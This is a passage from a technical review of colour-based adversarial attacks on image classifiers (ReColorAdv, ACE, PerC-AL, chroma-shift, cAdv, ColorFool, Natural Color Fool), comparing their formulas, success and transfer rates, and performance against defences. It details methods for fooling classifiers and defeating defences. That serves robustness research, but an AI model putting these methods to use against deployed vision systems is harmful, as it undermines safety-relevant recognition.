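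*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) describes whole-image hue shifts as weaker than ReColorAdv because they can change the picture in fewer ways. This may be true when both attacks must keep the change small. Without such a limit, Hosseini and Poovendran's search over two numbers reduced an L∞-trained model's accuracy much more than ReColorAdv has reduced that of similar models. Comparing colour attacks therefore requires knowing how far each may move a colour as well as how flexible it is.

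Dai and colleagues tested 16 defended models against nine types of attack, including ReColorAdv, at 20 strengths each. Every model, including those that did well on average, did worse than random guessing in its worst case.

### Converting images to greyscale

Converting images to greyscale before classifying them, a simple defence against colour changes, barely helped against ReColorAdv. Laidlaw and Feizi trained a CIFAR-10 model this way. Its accuracy under attack was 4.1%, compared with 3.0% for the ordinary model, and its accuracy on clean images was 88.3%, down from 92.2%. When they also trained on ReColorAdv, the greyscale model's accuracy under attack was 38.9%, compared with 45.8% for the colour model.

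Greyscale conversion fails as a defence because it preserves lightness, which ReColorAdv also changes. The attack can also use colour differences that the conversion removes. For example, a red and a green of equal lightness normally become the same grey, but if the attack first lightens the red and darkens the green, the greyscale picture gains a new edge.

Greyscale conversion could more easily block an attack that leaves lightness alone, though again with some loss of ordinary accuracy. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (2021) describes such an attack, which shifts only the colour information slightly across the image. *ALA* (2022) introduces an attack on lightness, which would largely survive the conversion.

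Greyscale conversion looks more useful if the attacker does not expect it. In *Adversarial Image Color Transformations in Explicit Color Filter Space*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) converted finished adversarial images to grey and counted how many still fooled a model. Images from the four colour attacks they tested lost more of their effect than images from pixel attacks. Of the four, ReColorAdv withstood the conversion best, and they think this is probably because it relies more on brightness than on colour. Laidlaw and Feizi's attacker faced a harder defence, a model trained on grey images, but could plan for the conversion and defeated the defence almost completely.

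### Adversarial Color Enhancement

ReColorAdv's grid of shifts is hard for a person to read. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *Adversarial Color Enhancement*, used a much simpler function, modelled on the "curves" tool in photo-editing software. A curve assigns a new brightness to each old brightness in a colour channel. Their attack, ACE, builds the curve from $K$ straight pieces and adjusts how steep each piece is. For a pixel value $x$ that falls in piece $k$, the new value is

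$$F_\theta(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\theta_i + \big(Kx-(k-1)\big)\,\theta_k, \qquad 0 \le \theta_i \le 1, \quad \sum_{i=1}^{K}\theta_i = 1 .$$

Each $\theta_i$ is how much the curve rises over one piece. With four pieces that each rise by 0.25, the curve is a straight diagonal and the picture does not change. If the rises are 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, a value of 0.6 falls 40% of the way through the third piece and becomes 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.52.

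ACE's curve never goes down, so a value that was higher than another in the same channel cannot end up lower. ReColorAdv has no such rule. ACE is also more restricted because it handles red, green and blue separately, so a pixel's new red value depends only on its old red value. Laidlaw and Feizi had tried treating the three CIELUV coordinates separately in ReColorAdv, which weakened the attack slightly, leaving an undefended model with 8.4% accuracy instead of 4.4%.

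To find a curve, ACE uses gradients to minimise

$$f(F_\theta(x)) + \lambda \sum_i (\theta_i - 1/K)^2 .$$

Here $f$ measures the correct class's lead over the other classes, much as in ReColorAdv. The second term, the plausibility constraint, penalises curves that differ from the straight diagonal. Zhao and colleagues used 64 pieces and $\lambda = 5$. With $\lambda = 0$, some pictures took on unrealistic colours. The constraint sets no maximum on how much any pixel can change.

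They attacked Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, then tested the altered images on four other networks. They ran ReColorAdv at about its original limit and at a looser one. The table gives success rates as percentages and the largest change to a pixel value on the 0-to-255 scale. The transfer results count only images that both networks labelled the same way before the attack.

| Attack | Inception-v3 | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | VGG19 | DenseNet-121 | Largest change |
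|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReColorAdv, limit 0.06 | 79.3 | 9.8 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 64 |
| ReColorAdv, limit 0.2 | 89.2 | 31.2 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 10.8 | 97 |
| ACE | 93.2 | 41.1 | 16.4 | 14.9 | 12.4 | 46 |

ACE clearly beats ReColorAdv at the original limit. At the looser limit, the two transfer about equally well to every network except AlexNet, the oldest of the four. ACE does this with a smaller maximum change because its curves spread the edit across the picture. Most ACE images still don't fool networks other than the one they were built on.

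Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Color Fool*, found the opposite order with default settings. They built images on ResNet-18 and tried them on eight other networks, and ReColorAdv had the higher success rate on seven. On VGG-19, it reached 39.9%, compared with 26.0% for ACE. The rates for both attacks are inflated because they include images that the target network already got wrong, which made up 11.4% for VGG-19. Which attack transfers better seems to depend on the settings and the network used to build the images.

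The evidence on appearance is also mixed. In the 2020 paper, Zhao and colleagues judged from examples that ACE images looked smoother and had fewer colour stains than those from the looser ReColorAdv. They later developed ACE into AdvCF, which replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on how much steeper one piece of the curve may be than another. When they asked 262 people which of two altered images they would rather share on social media, respondents chose ReColorAdv's image over AdvCF's 67.1% of the time.

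An ordinary photo filter lowers a classifier's accuracy much less than a curve chosen to cause errors. Zhao and colleagues applied two popular Instagram styles, which reduced accuracy from 95.1% to 86.2% and 87.8%. They then used AdvCF to search for images that resembled each filtered picture but that the model misclassified. Accuracy fell to 8.7% and 8.5%.

The original ACE experiments included no adversarially trained models, but Zhao and colleagues tested AdvCF against such models on CIFAR-10. They allowed one piece of the curve to be up to eight times as steep as another, which could strongly stretch contrast in some tones and flatten it in others. AdvCF reduced an L∞-trained model's accuracy from 86.7% to 16.5%, whereas similar models kept 50% to 60% under ReColorAdv. Training on AdvCF raised accuracy under that attack to 54.0%, but the resulting model scored 5.5% against small pixel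 changes, slightly below the 7.8% of a model with no adversarial training.

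## Limiting the attack by perceived colour difference

ReColorAdv and ACE keep a picture plausible by applying one rule to all its pixels. An attacker can instead change each pixel separately and measure the changes with a formula that follows human colour vision. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2019) did this in *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance*, using CIEDE2000, which the International Commission on Illumination published in 2001. ReColorAdv limits its changes by plain distance in CIELUV, which matches perceived difference less closely than CIEDE2000 does.

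### The CIEDE2000 formula

CIEDE2000 takes two CIELAB colours and compares their lightness, chroma and hue. Chroma is a colour's distance from grey, and hue is its angle around the grey axis. The formula combines the three differences, $\Delta L'$, $\Delta C'$ and $\Delta H'$:

$$\Delta E_{00} = \sqrt{\Big(\frac{\Delta L'}{S_L}\Big)^2 + \Big(\frac{\Delta C'}{S_C}\Big)^2 + \Big(\frac{\Delta H'}{S_H}\Big)^2 + R_T\,\frac{\Delta C'}{S_C}\,\frac{\Delta H'}{S_H}}$$

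The primes mark an adjustment that stretches the green–red coordinate by up to half for colours near grey. The full formula has three more constants, which are usually 1. Sharma, Wu and Dalal (2005), in *The CIEDE2000 Color-Difference Formula*, set out the weighting terms, in which a bar means the average of the two colours:

$$S_L = 1+\frac{0.015(\bar L-50)^2}{\sqrt{20+(\bar L-50)^2}}, \qquad S_C = 1+0.045\,\bar C', \qquad S_H = 1+0.015\,\bar C'\,T$$

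A larger weighting term makes a difference count for less. $S_L$ is 1 for mid-tones and about 1.75 near black or white. $S_C$ is 1 for grey and 5.5 at a chroma of 100, so a change in chroma counts less than a fifth as much in a colour that vivid as in grey. $S_H$ also grows with chroma, at a rate that depends on the hue through $T$.

The rotation term $R_T$ is close to zero except around a hue angle of 275° (blue), where it makes the result depend on whether chroma and hue change in the same direction. A blue that becomes more vivid gets a lower score if it also becomes more purple than if it becomes less purple. Sharma and colleagues give a pair of blues with a difference of 2.04, which would be 1.00 if only the direction of the hue change were reversed. Code that ignores the signs also returns 1.00 for the original pair, an error that Sharma and colleagues found in software online.

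### Two equal changes in RGB

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the formula with a bright green patch, RGB (15, 240, 15). Noise of up to 15 steps is visible in the patch's green channel but not its blue channel. The table shows the effect of raising one channel by the full 15 steps, calculated with the standard sRGB conversion. Each cell gives the difference before and after division by its weighting term.

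| Change | Lightness | Chroma | Hue | CIEDE2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green 240 → 255 | 4.65 → 3.04 | 5.49 → 0.88 | −0.05 → −0.01 | 3.17 |
| Blue 15 → 30 | 0.03 → 0.02 | −1.75 → −0.29 | 1.26 → 0.38 | 0.48 |

Every Lp norm in RGB treats these changes as equal, but CIEDE2000 rates the green change more than six times as large as the blue one, mostly because green light adds so much lightness. In *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020) describe CIEDE2000 differences below 1 as imperceptible and those from 2 to 10 as visible at a glance. By that guide, a viewer would see the green change and miss the blue one. An attacker who minimises CIEDE2000 can therefore make larger changes to the blue channel here than one who minimises an RGB norm.

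### PerC-C&W and PerC-AL

PerC-C&W adapts a well-known white-box attack by Carlini and Wagner, called C&W, which looks for the change with the smallest L2 length that fools a model. Zhao and colleagues replaced that length with the colour distance:

$$\min_{x'} \; \|\Delta E_{00}(x,x')\|_2 + \lambda f(x'), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

The first term is the square root of the sum of squared CIEDE2000 differences over all pixels. In the second term, $Z(x')_i$ is the model's score for class $i$, and $t$ is the wrong class the attacker wants. This term falls until the score for class $t$ exceeds every other class's score by $\kappa$, so a larger $\kappa$ means the model must be more confident in the wrong class.

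The weight $\lambda$ is hard to choose. If it is too small, the attack never fools the model, and if it is too large, the image changes more than necessary. The best value differs from image to image, so PerC-C&W repeats its search for up to nine values, with 1,000 steps for each.

PerC-AL avoids this by optimising one goal at a time. It starts from the original image. At each step, if the current version does not yet fool the model, PerC-AL follows the gradient that makes the target class more likely. Otherwise, it follows the gradient that reduces the colour distance. The image therefore crosses the boundary between the two labels repeatedly, in steps that get smaller. After each step, PerC-AL rounds the pixels to values that an ordinary image file can store. It returns the successful version with the smallest colour distance.

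### Success, size and transfer

Zhao and colleagues attacked Inception-v3 using 1,000 photographs of 299 by 299 pixels, each with a chosen wrong label as the target. They compared their two attacks with C&W, DDN (a faster L2 attack) and I-FGSM (which minimises the largest change to any pixel value). All five succeeded on every image. The table gives the average size of the changes in the longest searches. L2 is calculated from pixel values between 0 and 1, and the largest change is given in steps on the 0-to-255 scale.

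| Attack | L2 | Largest change | Total colour distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 2.51 | 1.59 | 318.0 |
| C&W | 0.92 | 8.45 | 114.4 |
| DDN | 0.82 | 7.62 | 111.7 |
| PerC-C&W | 1.22 | 15.57 | 67.8 |
| PerC-AL | 1.13 | 17.04 | 57.1 |

PerC-AL's changes have half the colour distance of those made by C&W and DDN, but its largest pixel change is twice as big. Dividing the total colour distances by 299, the square root of the number of pixels, gives a typical difference per pixel of 0.19 for PerC-AL and 0.38 for C&W. Both are well below 1, so a viewer might see no difference between the two attacks, although single pixels can change far more than average. Zhao and colleagues accept that their method may offer little benefit when the changes are small.

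Zhao and colleagues expect limiting perceived colour difference to help more when the attacker wants a confident mistake. With $\kappa = 40$ and any wrong label allowed, the typical perceived colour difference was 0.81 for C&W and 0.39 for PerC-AL. They judged from examples that the PerC-AL images looked better, but did not test this with viewers.

These high-confidence images rarely transferred to other networks. On the 767 photographs that all four networks labelled correctly before the attack, PerC-AL's images fooled VGG-16 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.7% for DDN (a difference of about a dozen photographs) and 5.1% for C&W. On ResNet-152, PerC-AL and DDN tied at 2.4%. I-FGSM transferred best to every network, reaching 10.6% on VGG-16, but its noise was much more visible.

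Results were similar when Zhao and colleagues compressed the images as JPEGs, which removes some fine detail, or reduced the number of colour levels. Images from PerC-C&W still fooled the classifier more often than those from C&W, and images from PerC-AL more often than those from DDN, but images from I-FGSM did so most often. Larger pixel changes seem to help an attack survive processing, and measuring perceived colour difference lets an attacker make some of these changes less visible.

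### Errors in the code

Rony and colleagues tested the published PerC code against the reference values from Sharma and colleagues and found that it calculated CIEDE2000 incorrectly. Its gradients were wrong too, so the attack was not minimising the true colour distance. The errors probably also affect the distances reported above.

Their own attack, ALMA, which used correct code and a different search method, needed much less colour change than PerC-AL. PerC-AL's median distance was about 3.5 times ALMA's on CIFAR-10 and 5.4 times on ImageNet. Part of the gap comes from the search method, but a C&W attack with correct CIEDE2000 code, essentially a repaired PerC-C&W, also clearly beat PerC-AL on both datasets. The original results therefore overstate how much colour change an attack needs by this measure.

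Rony and colleagues also attacked Lp-robust models on CIFAR-10. ALMA fooled nearly all of them because it can make as large a change as it needs, so the distance is more informative than the success rate. The median distance was 0.14 for an ordinary model, 2.08 for an L∞-trained model and 1.58 for an L2-trained one. These are totals for whole images on the researchers' own scale, so the threshold of 1 for a single pair of colours does not apply. Lp training made the necessary colour change more than ten times as large, but gave almost no protection against the hue-shift attack.

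That difference makes sense because PerC-C&W, PerC-AL and ALMA still change pixels separately. They hide noise in colours where people are less likely to see it, and a red car stays red. Tinting every pixel by a CIEDE2000 difference of 3 would give a total of 897 on Zhao and colleagues' photographs, about sixteen times PerC-AL's average. Minimising the total therefore discourages recolouring, and the results are not semantic adversarial examples. Zhao and colleagues chose not to use recolouring because its smaller range of possible changes limits an attack's strength, although they published a recolouring attack, ACE, a year later.

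### From uniform patches to photographs

Colour scientists fitted CIEDE2000 to judgments of small differences between uniform patches. The sum of these differences over a photograph doesn't depend on where the changed pixels are. Scattered specks and a single blotch can have the same total, but the blotch is usually easier to see.

Zhao and colleagues partly address this with a version of PerC-AL that measures how much the pixel values vary within each 3-by-3 square. It gives colour changes less weight where the variation is high, which moves the noise from smooth areas into textured ones. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that smooth areas of weak colour remain a problem. This is partly because the weighting term $S_C$ is close to 1 near grey, so a change in chroma counts almost in full.

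*Measuring Perceptual Color Differences of Smartphone Photographs* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) tested the CIEDE2000 formula on whole pictures. Twenty people rated the colour difference in 30,000 pairs of photographs, made with different phones, filters and editing settings. The average CIEDE2000 difference had a correlation of 0.73 with their ratings, or 0.83 for pairs that lined up exactly. The ratings from two random halves of the panel had a correlation of about 0.87.

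A spatial version of the formula, which first blurs the images to imitate the eye, did no better, at 0.70 and 0.82. These photographs differed in overall colour, though, and blurring should matter more for pixel noise because the eye averages fine specks together. The good result for aligned pairs is therefore weak evidence that CIEDE2000 accurately measures how visible PerC-AL's changes are.

The formula is also unsuitable for large changes. *CSV* (2018), which introduces an image-quality measure, gives an example in which the CIEDE2000 difference is higher for two similar tones (27.96) than for two less similar ones (27.27). A limit based on the formula would not make sense for an attack that repaints a car. BSI's standard, *Colorimetry CIEDE2000 colour difference formula*, excludes colours that look like light sources or mirror-like reflections, and photographs often contain both.

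### Moving colour without moving shape

Like image compression, the chroma-shift attack relies on people being less sensitive to errors in colour than in brightness. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift*, Aydin, Sen and colleagues convert a picture to YUV, which has one brightness channel and two colour channels. Each pixel keeps its brightness but takes its colour from a nearby point in the original, blended from the four pixels around that point. The colours shift slightly relative to the shapes, as in a badly aligned print. Areas of even colour hardly change, because neighbouring pixels have the same colour.

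The attack uses gradients to choose the direction and distance of each shift. One version sets no limit on the distance, while a "subpixel" version keeps it below one pixel in each direction. Neither version limits the colour change with CIEDE2000 or an Lp norm.

Aydin and colleagues left out pictures with little colour, about 15% of the CIFAR-10 test set. On the rest, the unlimited version fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 98.1% of the time and the subpixel version 88.8%. The subpixel images had the same average LPIPS distance as C&W's, 0.006, but C&W succeeded every time. On larger photographs, when the attacks had to produce chosen wrong labels, the subpixel version had a lower LPIPS distance than C&W (0.008 compared with 0.013) but succeeded less often (86.8% compared with 100%). *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) cautions that a lower score of this kind does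 not establish that people cannot see a change.

Aydin and colleagues also asked 77 people whether two pictures shown side by side were the same. Participants said yes for 87.0% of identical pairs, 77.5% of chroma-shift pairs and 50.5% of pairs made with StAdv, which moves brightness along with colour. Chroma-shift was much harder to notice than StAdv, but participants still reported a difference more often than they did for identical pairs. The test used only ten photographs.

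Against an L∞-trained ResNet-50, both versions of chroma-shift had a fooling rate of 67%, compared with 68% for C&W and 27% for StAdv. C&W has no fixed limit on the size of its perturbations, and it succeeded on every image when Rony and colleagues ran it against two other robust CIFAR-10 models. Its lower rate here suggests that the search was too weak to show how often these attacks can succeed.

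Greyscale conversion should remove nearly all of the chroma-shift attack, but it reduced accuracy on clean images from 93.7% to 86.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 92.6% to 79.5% on the larger photographs. *Attack Type Agnostic Perceptual Enhancement of Adversarial Images* (2019) instead reduces the noise in the colour channels to make existing attacks less visible.

### Recent uses and criticism

Researchers still treat PerC-AL as a standard example of an attack based on perception. *DASH* (2025) lists it as one, but describes it as adding a colour-distance term to the objective, which fits PerC-C&W better. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) constrains perceptual colour difference, RGB values and saturation to make adversarial patches blend into traffic signs.

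Fazlija and colleagues consider attacks limited by perceptual measures more promising than Lp attacks, but argue that any perceptual limit makes an attack less effective. PerC-AL's poor transfer to other models supports this criticism, although its perfect success rate on Inception-v3 does not.

*Anti-I2V* (2026) alters photographs so that video generators cannot easily animate the people in them. On all four measures, changes made in CIELAB alone protected the photographs less well than changes made in RGB. Combining CIELAB changes with changes to the image's frequencies (its coarse and fine patterns) matched RGB on one measure and beat it on the other three.

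## Recolouring chosen regions of an image

ReColorAdv and ACE apply one rule to every pixel, whether it belongs to a lawn or to a green car. People accept a car in almost any colour, but a purple lawn looks wrong. An attacker who knows which regions can plausibly change colour can make large changes there and only slight changes elsewhere.

The main attacks built on this idea differ in where they get their believable colours. cAdv uses a neural network that colours greyscale photographs. ColorFool uses fixed rules for people, plants, water and sky. Natural Color Fool (NCF) uses colours collected from real photographs. We can compare them using an example photograph of a street with a red car on a grey road, a pedestrian, a row of trees and a blue sky.

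### cAdv and the colourisation network

Bhattad and colleagues built cAdv around an existing colourisation network. The network takes a picture's CIELAB lightness channel, a few patches of colour called hints, and a mask marking where the hints go. Normally a person supplies the hints, such as a dab of red on a car, and the network colours the whole picture, mostly staying within the edges of objects.

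cAdv discards the photograph's own colours, keeps its lightness, and searches for hints that lead to a wrong label:

$$(M^*, X_{ab}^*) = \arg\min_{M,\,X_{ab}} J\big(F(C(X_L, X_{ab}, M)),\, t\big)$$

Here $C$ is the colourisation network, $X_L$ the lightness, $X_{ab}$ the hints and $M$ the mask. The loss $J$ is low when the classifier $F$ gives the wrong label $t$ that the attacker chose. The search uses the classifier's gradients, so cAdv is a white-box attack. The search stops once the classifier gives the label $t$ and its confidence has almost stopped changing.

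To keep the result believable, Bhattad and colleagues start the search with hints that carry the photograph's true colours, placed where a change would look odd. They find these places by blurring the colours slightly and sorting the pixels into eight groups of similar colour. For each pixel, the colourisation network gives every possible colour $c$ a probability $p_c$. The spread of these probabilities is their entropy:

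$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

The entropy is 0 if the network puts all its probability on one colour, and 3 if it divides the probability evenly among eight. Bhattad and colleagues average the entropy over each group and place the hints in the groups with the lowest averages. They usually use 50 hints in four of the eight groups.

In the street scene, the road, sky and leaves would probably have low entropy, because most roads are grey and most leaves are green. They get hints that keep them near their original colours. The car could be almost any colour, so it gets no hints and can change the most. But the groups are based on colour, not objects, so a brick wall of the same red would be in the car's group and could change too. The search can also alter the initial hints, so a green road is unlikely but still possible.

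More hints do not always make the image look more natural. With 500 hints, the colours were often unrealistic because the search had to match many true colours while also changing the label. With 25 to 100 hints, the success rate on ResNet-50 stayed above 99%.

With its usual settings, cAdv made ResNet-50 give the chosen wrong label for 99.83% of photographs, which came from ten ImageNet classes and which the model had labelled correctly before the attack. The largest change to a pixel value in each image averaged 0.448 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 28 times the usual L∞ limit for ImageNet.

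Bhattad and colleagues then compressed the attacked images as JPEGs and tested them on ResNet-50 again. They also tried the images on two versions of the larger ResNet-152. The table gives the percentage of attacked images that still caused an error. BIM is a standard pixel attack.

| Attack | ResNet-50 after JPEG | Ordinary ResNet-152 | Adversarially trained ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 12.73 | 1.08 | 1.38 |
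| cAdv, hints in 1 group | 52.33 | 12.06 | 11.62 |
| cAdv, hints in 2 groups | 46.61 | 17.39 | 19.4 |
| cAdv, hints in 4 groups | 42.61 | 14.13 | 12.5 |
| cAdv, hints in 8 groups | 38.22 | 6.52 | 10.04 |

With hints in four groups, cAdv fooled the ordinary ResNet-152 14.13% of the time and the adversarially trained network 12.5% of the time. For two of the four versions of cAdv, the adversarially trained network made more errors than the ordinary one. Adversarial training therefore gave almost no protection against these images, though most of them fooled neither network. BIM fooled the adversarially trained network only 1.38% of the time, but its images rarely fooled the ordinary network either, so comparing the two attacks reveals little about the effect of the training.

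Hints in more groups keep more of the image close to its true colours, but the image is then less likely to fool the classifier after JPEG compression. Bhattad and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between realistic colours and an attack that works under other conditions.

### ColorFool's rules for people, plants, water and sky

ColorFool needs only the classifier's label for each version of a picture, not gradients. It first divides the picture into regions using a segmentation network, which assigns every pixel to a type of object or surface. It then treats people, vegetation, water and sky as sensitive regions, where viewers would notice an unusual colour.

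On trial $n$ out of at most $N$, ColorFool changes each sensitive region $S_k$ as follows:

$$\dot{S}_k = \gamma(S_k) + \frac{n}{N}\,\big[\,0,\; N_k^a,\; N_k^b\,\big]^T$$

The function $\gamma$ converts the region to CIELAB. The zero leaves lightness unchanged, while $N_k^a$ and $N_k^b$ are random shifts along the green–red and blue–yellow axes. The factor $n/N$ scales these shifts so that the first changes are small. For people, both shifts are zero. For vegetation, ColorFool draws shifts that would, if unscaled, move every pixel to the green side of one axis and the yellow side of the other. For water and sky, the unscaled shifts would move every pixel to the green and blue sides. These ranges come from earlier work in which people recommended colours for greyscale pictures. All other regions can shift by any amount in any direction. The search stops as soon as the label changes.

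Each range covers a quarter of the CIELAB colour plane. This is broad enough to include greens far more vivid than any leaf, but the vegetation range still excludes red autumn leaves and the sky range excludes sunsets. Keeping colours natural therefore depends in large part on increasing the size of the colour changes gradually. A picture that the classifier mislabels after a few trials barely changes, while one that takes hundreds of trials can end up garish.

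In the street scene, the pedestrian's skin and clothes keep their colours, the leaves stay between yellow and green, and the sky can turn turquoise. The car and the road are both free to change, but the published formula gives all the unprotected regions the same shift, so a convincing new colour for the car can ruin the road. For example, the car's red has a green–red coordinate of 59, and a shift of −80 brings it to −21, an olive green. The same shift takes the grey road from about 0 to −80, a green too vivid for an ordinary screen to show.

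*ColorFool* tests the attack on 3,000 ImageNet photographs, three from each class. The attack changed the predicted label 91.7% of the time for ResNet-50, 93.4% for ResNet-18 and 99.5% for AlexNet. These rates count any change from the model's label for the clean photograph, even if that label was wrong. ResNet-50 was only 72.6% accurate on the clean photographs, so some of the counted successes may have corrected an error.

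The rules protecting people, plants, water and sky barely reduce the attack's success rate, because they still allow many colour changes that cause misclassification. A version without the rules, which could turn a face blue, succeeded 94.8% of the time on ResNet-50. When the images made for ResNet-50 were tested on AlexNet, the success rate was 59.2% with the rules and 60.8% without them.

The same paper cites scores from NIMA, a network that predicts how people would rate a photograph's quality, as evidence that the images look good. ColorFool's images for ResNet-50 scored 5.24, against 5.23 for the clean photographs. But the version without region rules also scored 5.24, although ColorFool's designers call its colours unrealistic. NIMA evidently does not measure whether a colour suits an object. Fazlija and colleagues have since asked people to judge images from several colour attacks.

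ColorFool also withstood the defences tested against it. On CIFAR-10, it fooled an ordinary 110-layer ResNet 99.4% of the time, and a version that combined adversarial training with a loss function designed to keep the classes further apart 99.9% of the time. BIM's success rate fell from 96.9% on the first model to 50.0% on the second. On photographs of scenes classified by ResNet-50, a detector based on filters such as JPEG compression and blurring flagged 95% of BIM's images but only 25% of ColorFool's.

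*Back in Black* (Mahmood et al., 2021), a survey of black-box attacks, classes ColorFool as "non-traditional" because it disregards Lp norms. The survey also cautions that success rates are comparable only when attacks work under similar limits. BIM had to keep every pixel close to its original value, while ColorFool could eventually use almost the whole colour plane. ColorFool's 99.9% success rate therefore shows that training on BIM images does not protect a model from large colour changes, but not that its random search is a better search method than BIM's.

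### Natural Color Fool and its colour library

Yuan and colleagues object that ColorFool's list of sensitive regions depends on its designers' intuition and that cAdv keeps too much of the picture fixed. They built NCF's library of colours from a large collection of labelled scenes, covering 150 types of region, such as sky, road and car. They sorted the examples of each type into 20 styles and took the colours of one example from each style.

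To recolour a photograph, NCF divides it into regions and draws one set of colours from the library for each type. It mixes these sets in proportion to the area of each region, which gives a single target $H$ for the whole picture. Every pixel $x$, written as three CIELAB numbers, then changes by the same formula:

$$x' = T(x - \mu_x) + \mu_H, \qquad T\,\Sigma_x T^{\top} = \Sigma_H$$

Here $\mu_x$ and $\mu_H$ are the average colours of the photograph and the target. The matrices $\Sigma_x$ and $\Sigma_H$ record how much each of the three numbers varies and how they vary together. Many matrices $T$ would satisfy the second equation. Yuan and colleagues use the one that moves the colours least overall, which they can calculate directly:

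$$T = \Sigma_x^{-1/2}\big(\Sigma_x^{1/2}\,\Sigma_H\,\Sigma_x^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\,\Sigma_x^{-1/2}$$

In a simplified version of the street scene, 30% of the picture is blue sky with a blue–yellow coordinate of −30, 40% is road at 0, and 30% is trees at +30, so the average is 0. NCF picks a sunset orange at +30 for the sky and leaves the road and trees unchanged, so the target average is 18. For a single coordinate, $T$ is the target's standard deviation divided by the photograph's, which is about 0.63 here.

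| Region | Original | Drawn from the library | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | −30 | 30 | −1 |
| Road | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Trees | 30 | 30 | 37 |

NCF chooses colours region by region but applies them to the whole picture with one formula, much as ReColorAdv does. That formula cannot give sky and trees the same value when they started 60 units apart, nor can it turn the car green without changing a brick wall of the same red. The sky turns almost neutral instead of orange, and the road, which was supposed to stay grey, turns yellowish. The pedestrian's skin becomes warmer too, and the result resembles a photograph taken in warmer light.

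Region types are also broader than the classes a classifier distinguishes, so a colour that suits animals in general may not suit a white egret. ColorFool has the same problem, because animals and fruit are not on its protected list.

NCF then uses a substitute model to choose among the possible recolourings. It draws 50 random combinations from the library, keeps the one that brings the substitute closest to an error, and adjusts $T$ in 15 gradient steps. It repeats the whole procedure ten times and returns the best result. The fine-tuning solves

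$$\max_{T'} \; L\big(F_\phi(T'(x-\mu_x)+\mu_H),\, y\big) \quad \text{such that} \quad \|T-T'\|_\infty \le 0.2,$$

where $F_\phi$ is the substitute model and $L$ is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class $y$. No entry of $T$ may change by more than 0.2. This can still be a visible change. For a colour 60 units from the average along one axis, altering a single entry by 0.2 moves the result by 12 units, as much as ReColorAdv allows on a colour axis. From examples, Yuan and colleagues judge that the fine-tuning makes almost no difference to what people see.

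### Transfer to other networks

Yuan and colleagues tested these attacks with the same ResNet-18 transfer test as ReColorAdv and ACE, using 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs. The table shows the percentage of images each network mislabelled, including those it mislabelled before the attack. DeiT-S is a transformer, and its architecture is very different from those of the other networks in the table.

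| Attack | ResNet-18 (attacked directly) | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1 | 11.4 | 7.5 | 5.8 |
| Hue shift | 93.4 | 46.9 | 37.0 | 22.2 |
| cAdv | 100.0 | 40.8 | 41.2 | 30.4 |
| ColorFool | 93.0 | 27.8 | 22.9 | 9.2 |
| NCF | 92.9 | 72.1 | 66.7 | 32.8 |

NCF was the weakest of the four on ResNet-18 itself but transferred best. VGG-19 mislabelled 72.1% of NCF's images, compared with 11.4% of the clean photographs. Assuming VGG-19 still mislabelled every photograph it had originally got wrong, NCF made it mislabel about 69% of those it had originally got right, compared with 33% for cAdv and 19% for ColorFool. On DeiT-S, NCF's lead over cAdv was only 2.4 percentage points.

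ColorFool transferred worst, even though it can recolour most of a street scene without restriction. One likely reason is that it stops at the first colour that changes the attacked model's label, which may be a small change that other networks tolerate. NCF always completes its search and keeps the image with the strongest effect on the substitute model. *ColorFool* reports results consistent with this explanation. Images made for AlexNet, which is easy to fool, worked on ResNet-50 only 11.4% of the time, while 59.2% of images made for ResNet-50 worked on AlexNet.

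Much of NCF's success does not depend on the substitute model. When Yuan and colleagues applied one random combination of colours from the library, unchanged, VGG-19's error rate rose from 11.4% to 30.9%. Using Inception-v3 to choose the best of 50 combinations raised it to 42.2%, and the full method raised it to 57.7%. So about two fifths of the full method's increase came from an ordinary-looking colour change chosen without using a classifier. Fine-tuning without the library raised the error rate to only 18.6%.

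### Results against defences

Yuan and colleagues also tested defended models, this time with images made on Inception-v3. The average error rate over 11 defences was 48.1% for NCF, 38.1% for the hue-shift attack, 34.8% for ColorFool and 27.9% for cAdv. The same defences mislabelled an average of about 16% of clean photographs. The table gives some of the individual results, again with the original errors included.

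| Defence | No attack | Hue shift | cAdv | ColorFool | NCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression, VGG-19 | 17.4 | 52.7 | 30.6 | 42.1 | 62.6 |
| Greyscale conversion, VGG-19 | 26.7 | 33.6 | 27.8 | 31.1 | 37.9 |
| HGD (a network that removes noise) | 2.0 | 11.5 | 10.5 | 7.5 | 23.5 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-152 | 29.2 | 55.6 | 42.8 | 57.5 | 61.2 |
| Adversarially trained ResNeXt with denoising layers | 19.8 | 50.1 | 33.1 | 46.3 | 60.1 |

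The adversarially trained networks mislabelled many photographs even before recolouring, so their raw figures are hard to compare with those for ordinary networks. The next table shows the share of each network's correctly labelled photographs that it mislabelled after recolouring, assuming that its original errors remained errors.

| Network | Hue shift | cAdv | ColorFool | NCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
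| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 31% | 14% | 19% | 43% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-152 | 37% | 19% | 40% | 45% |

The adversarially trained network lost a larger share under every attack, and twice the share under ColorFool. The networks also differ in depth, so adversarial training may not fully explain the difference. But Kihara and colleagues similarly found that an L∞-trained network lost more accuracy than others when they rotated the hue of its images. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the denoising layers fail because they remove fine, noise-like patterns, and a smooth recolouring contains few of these.

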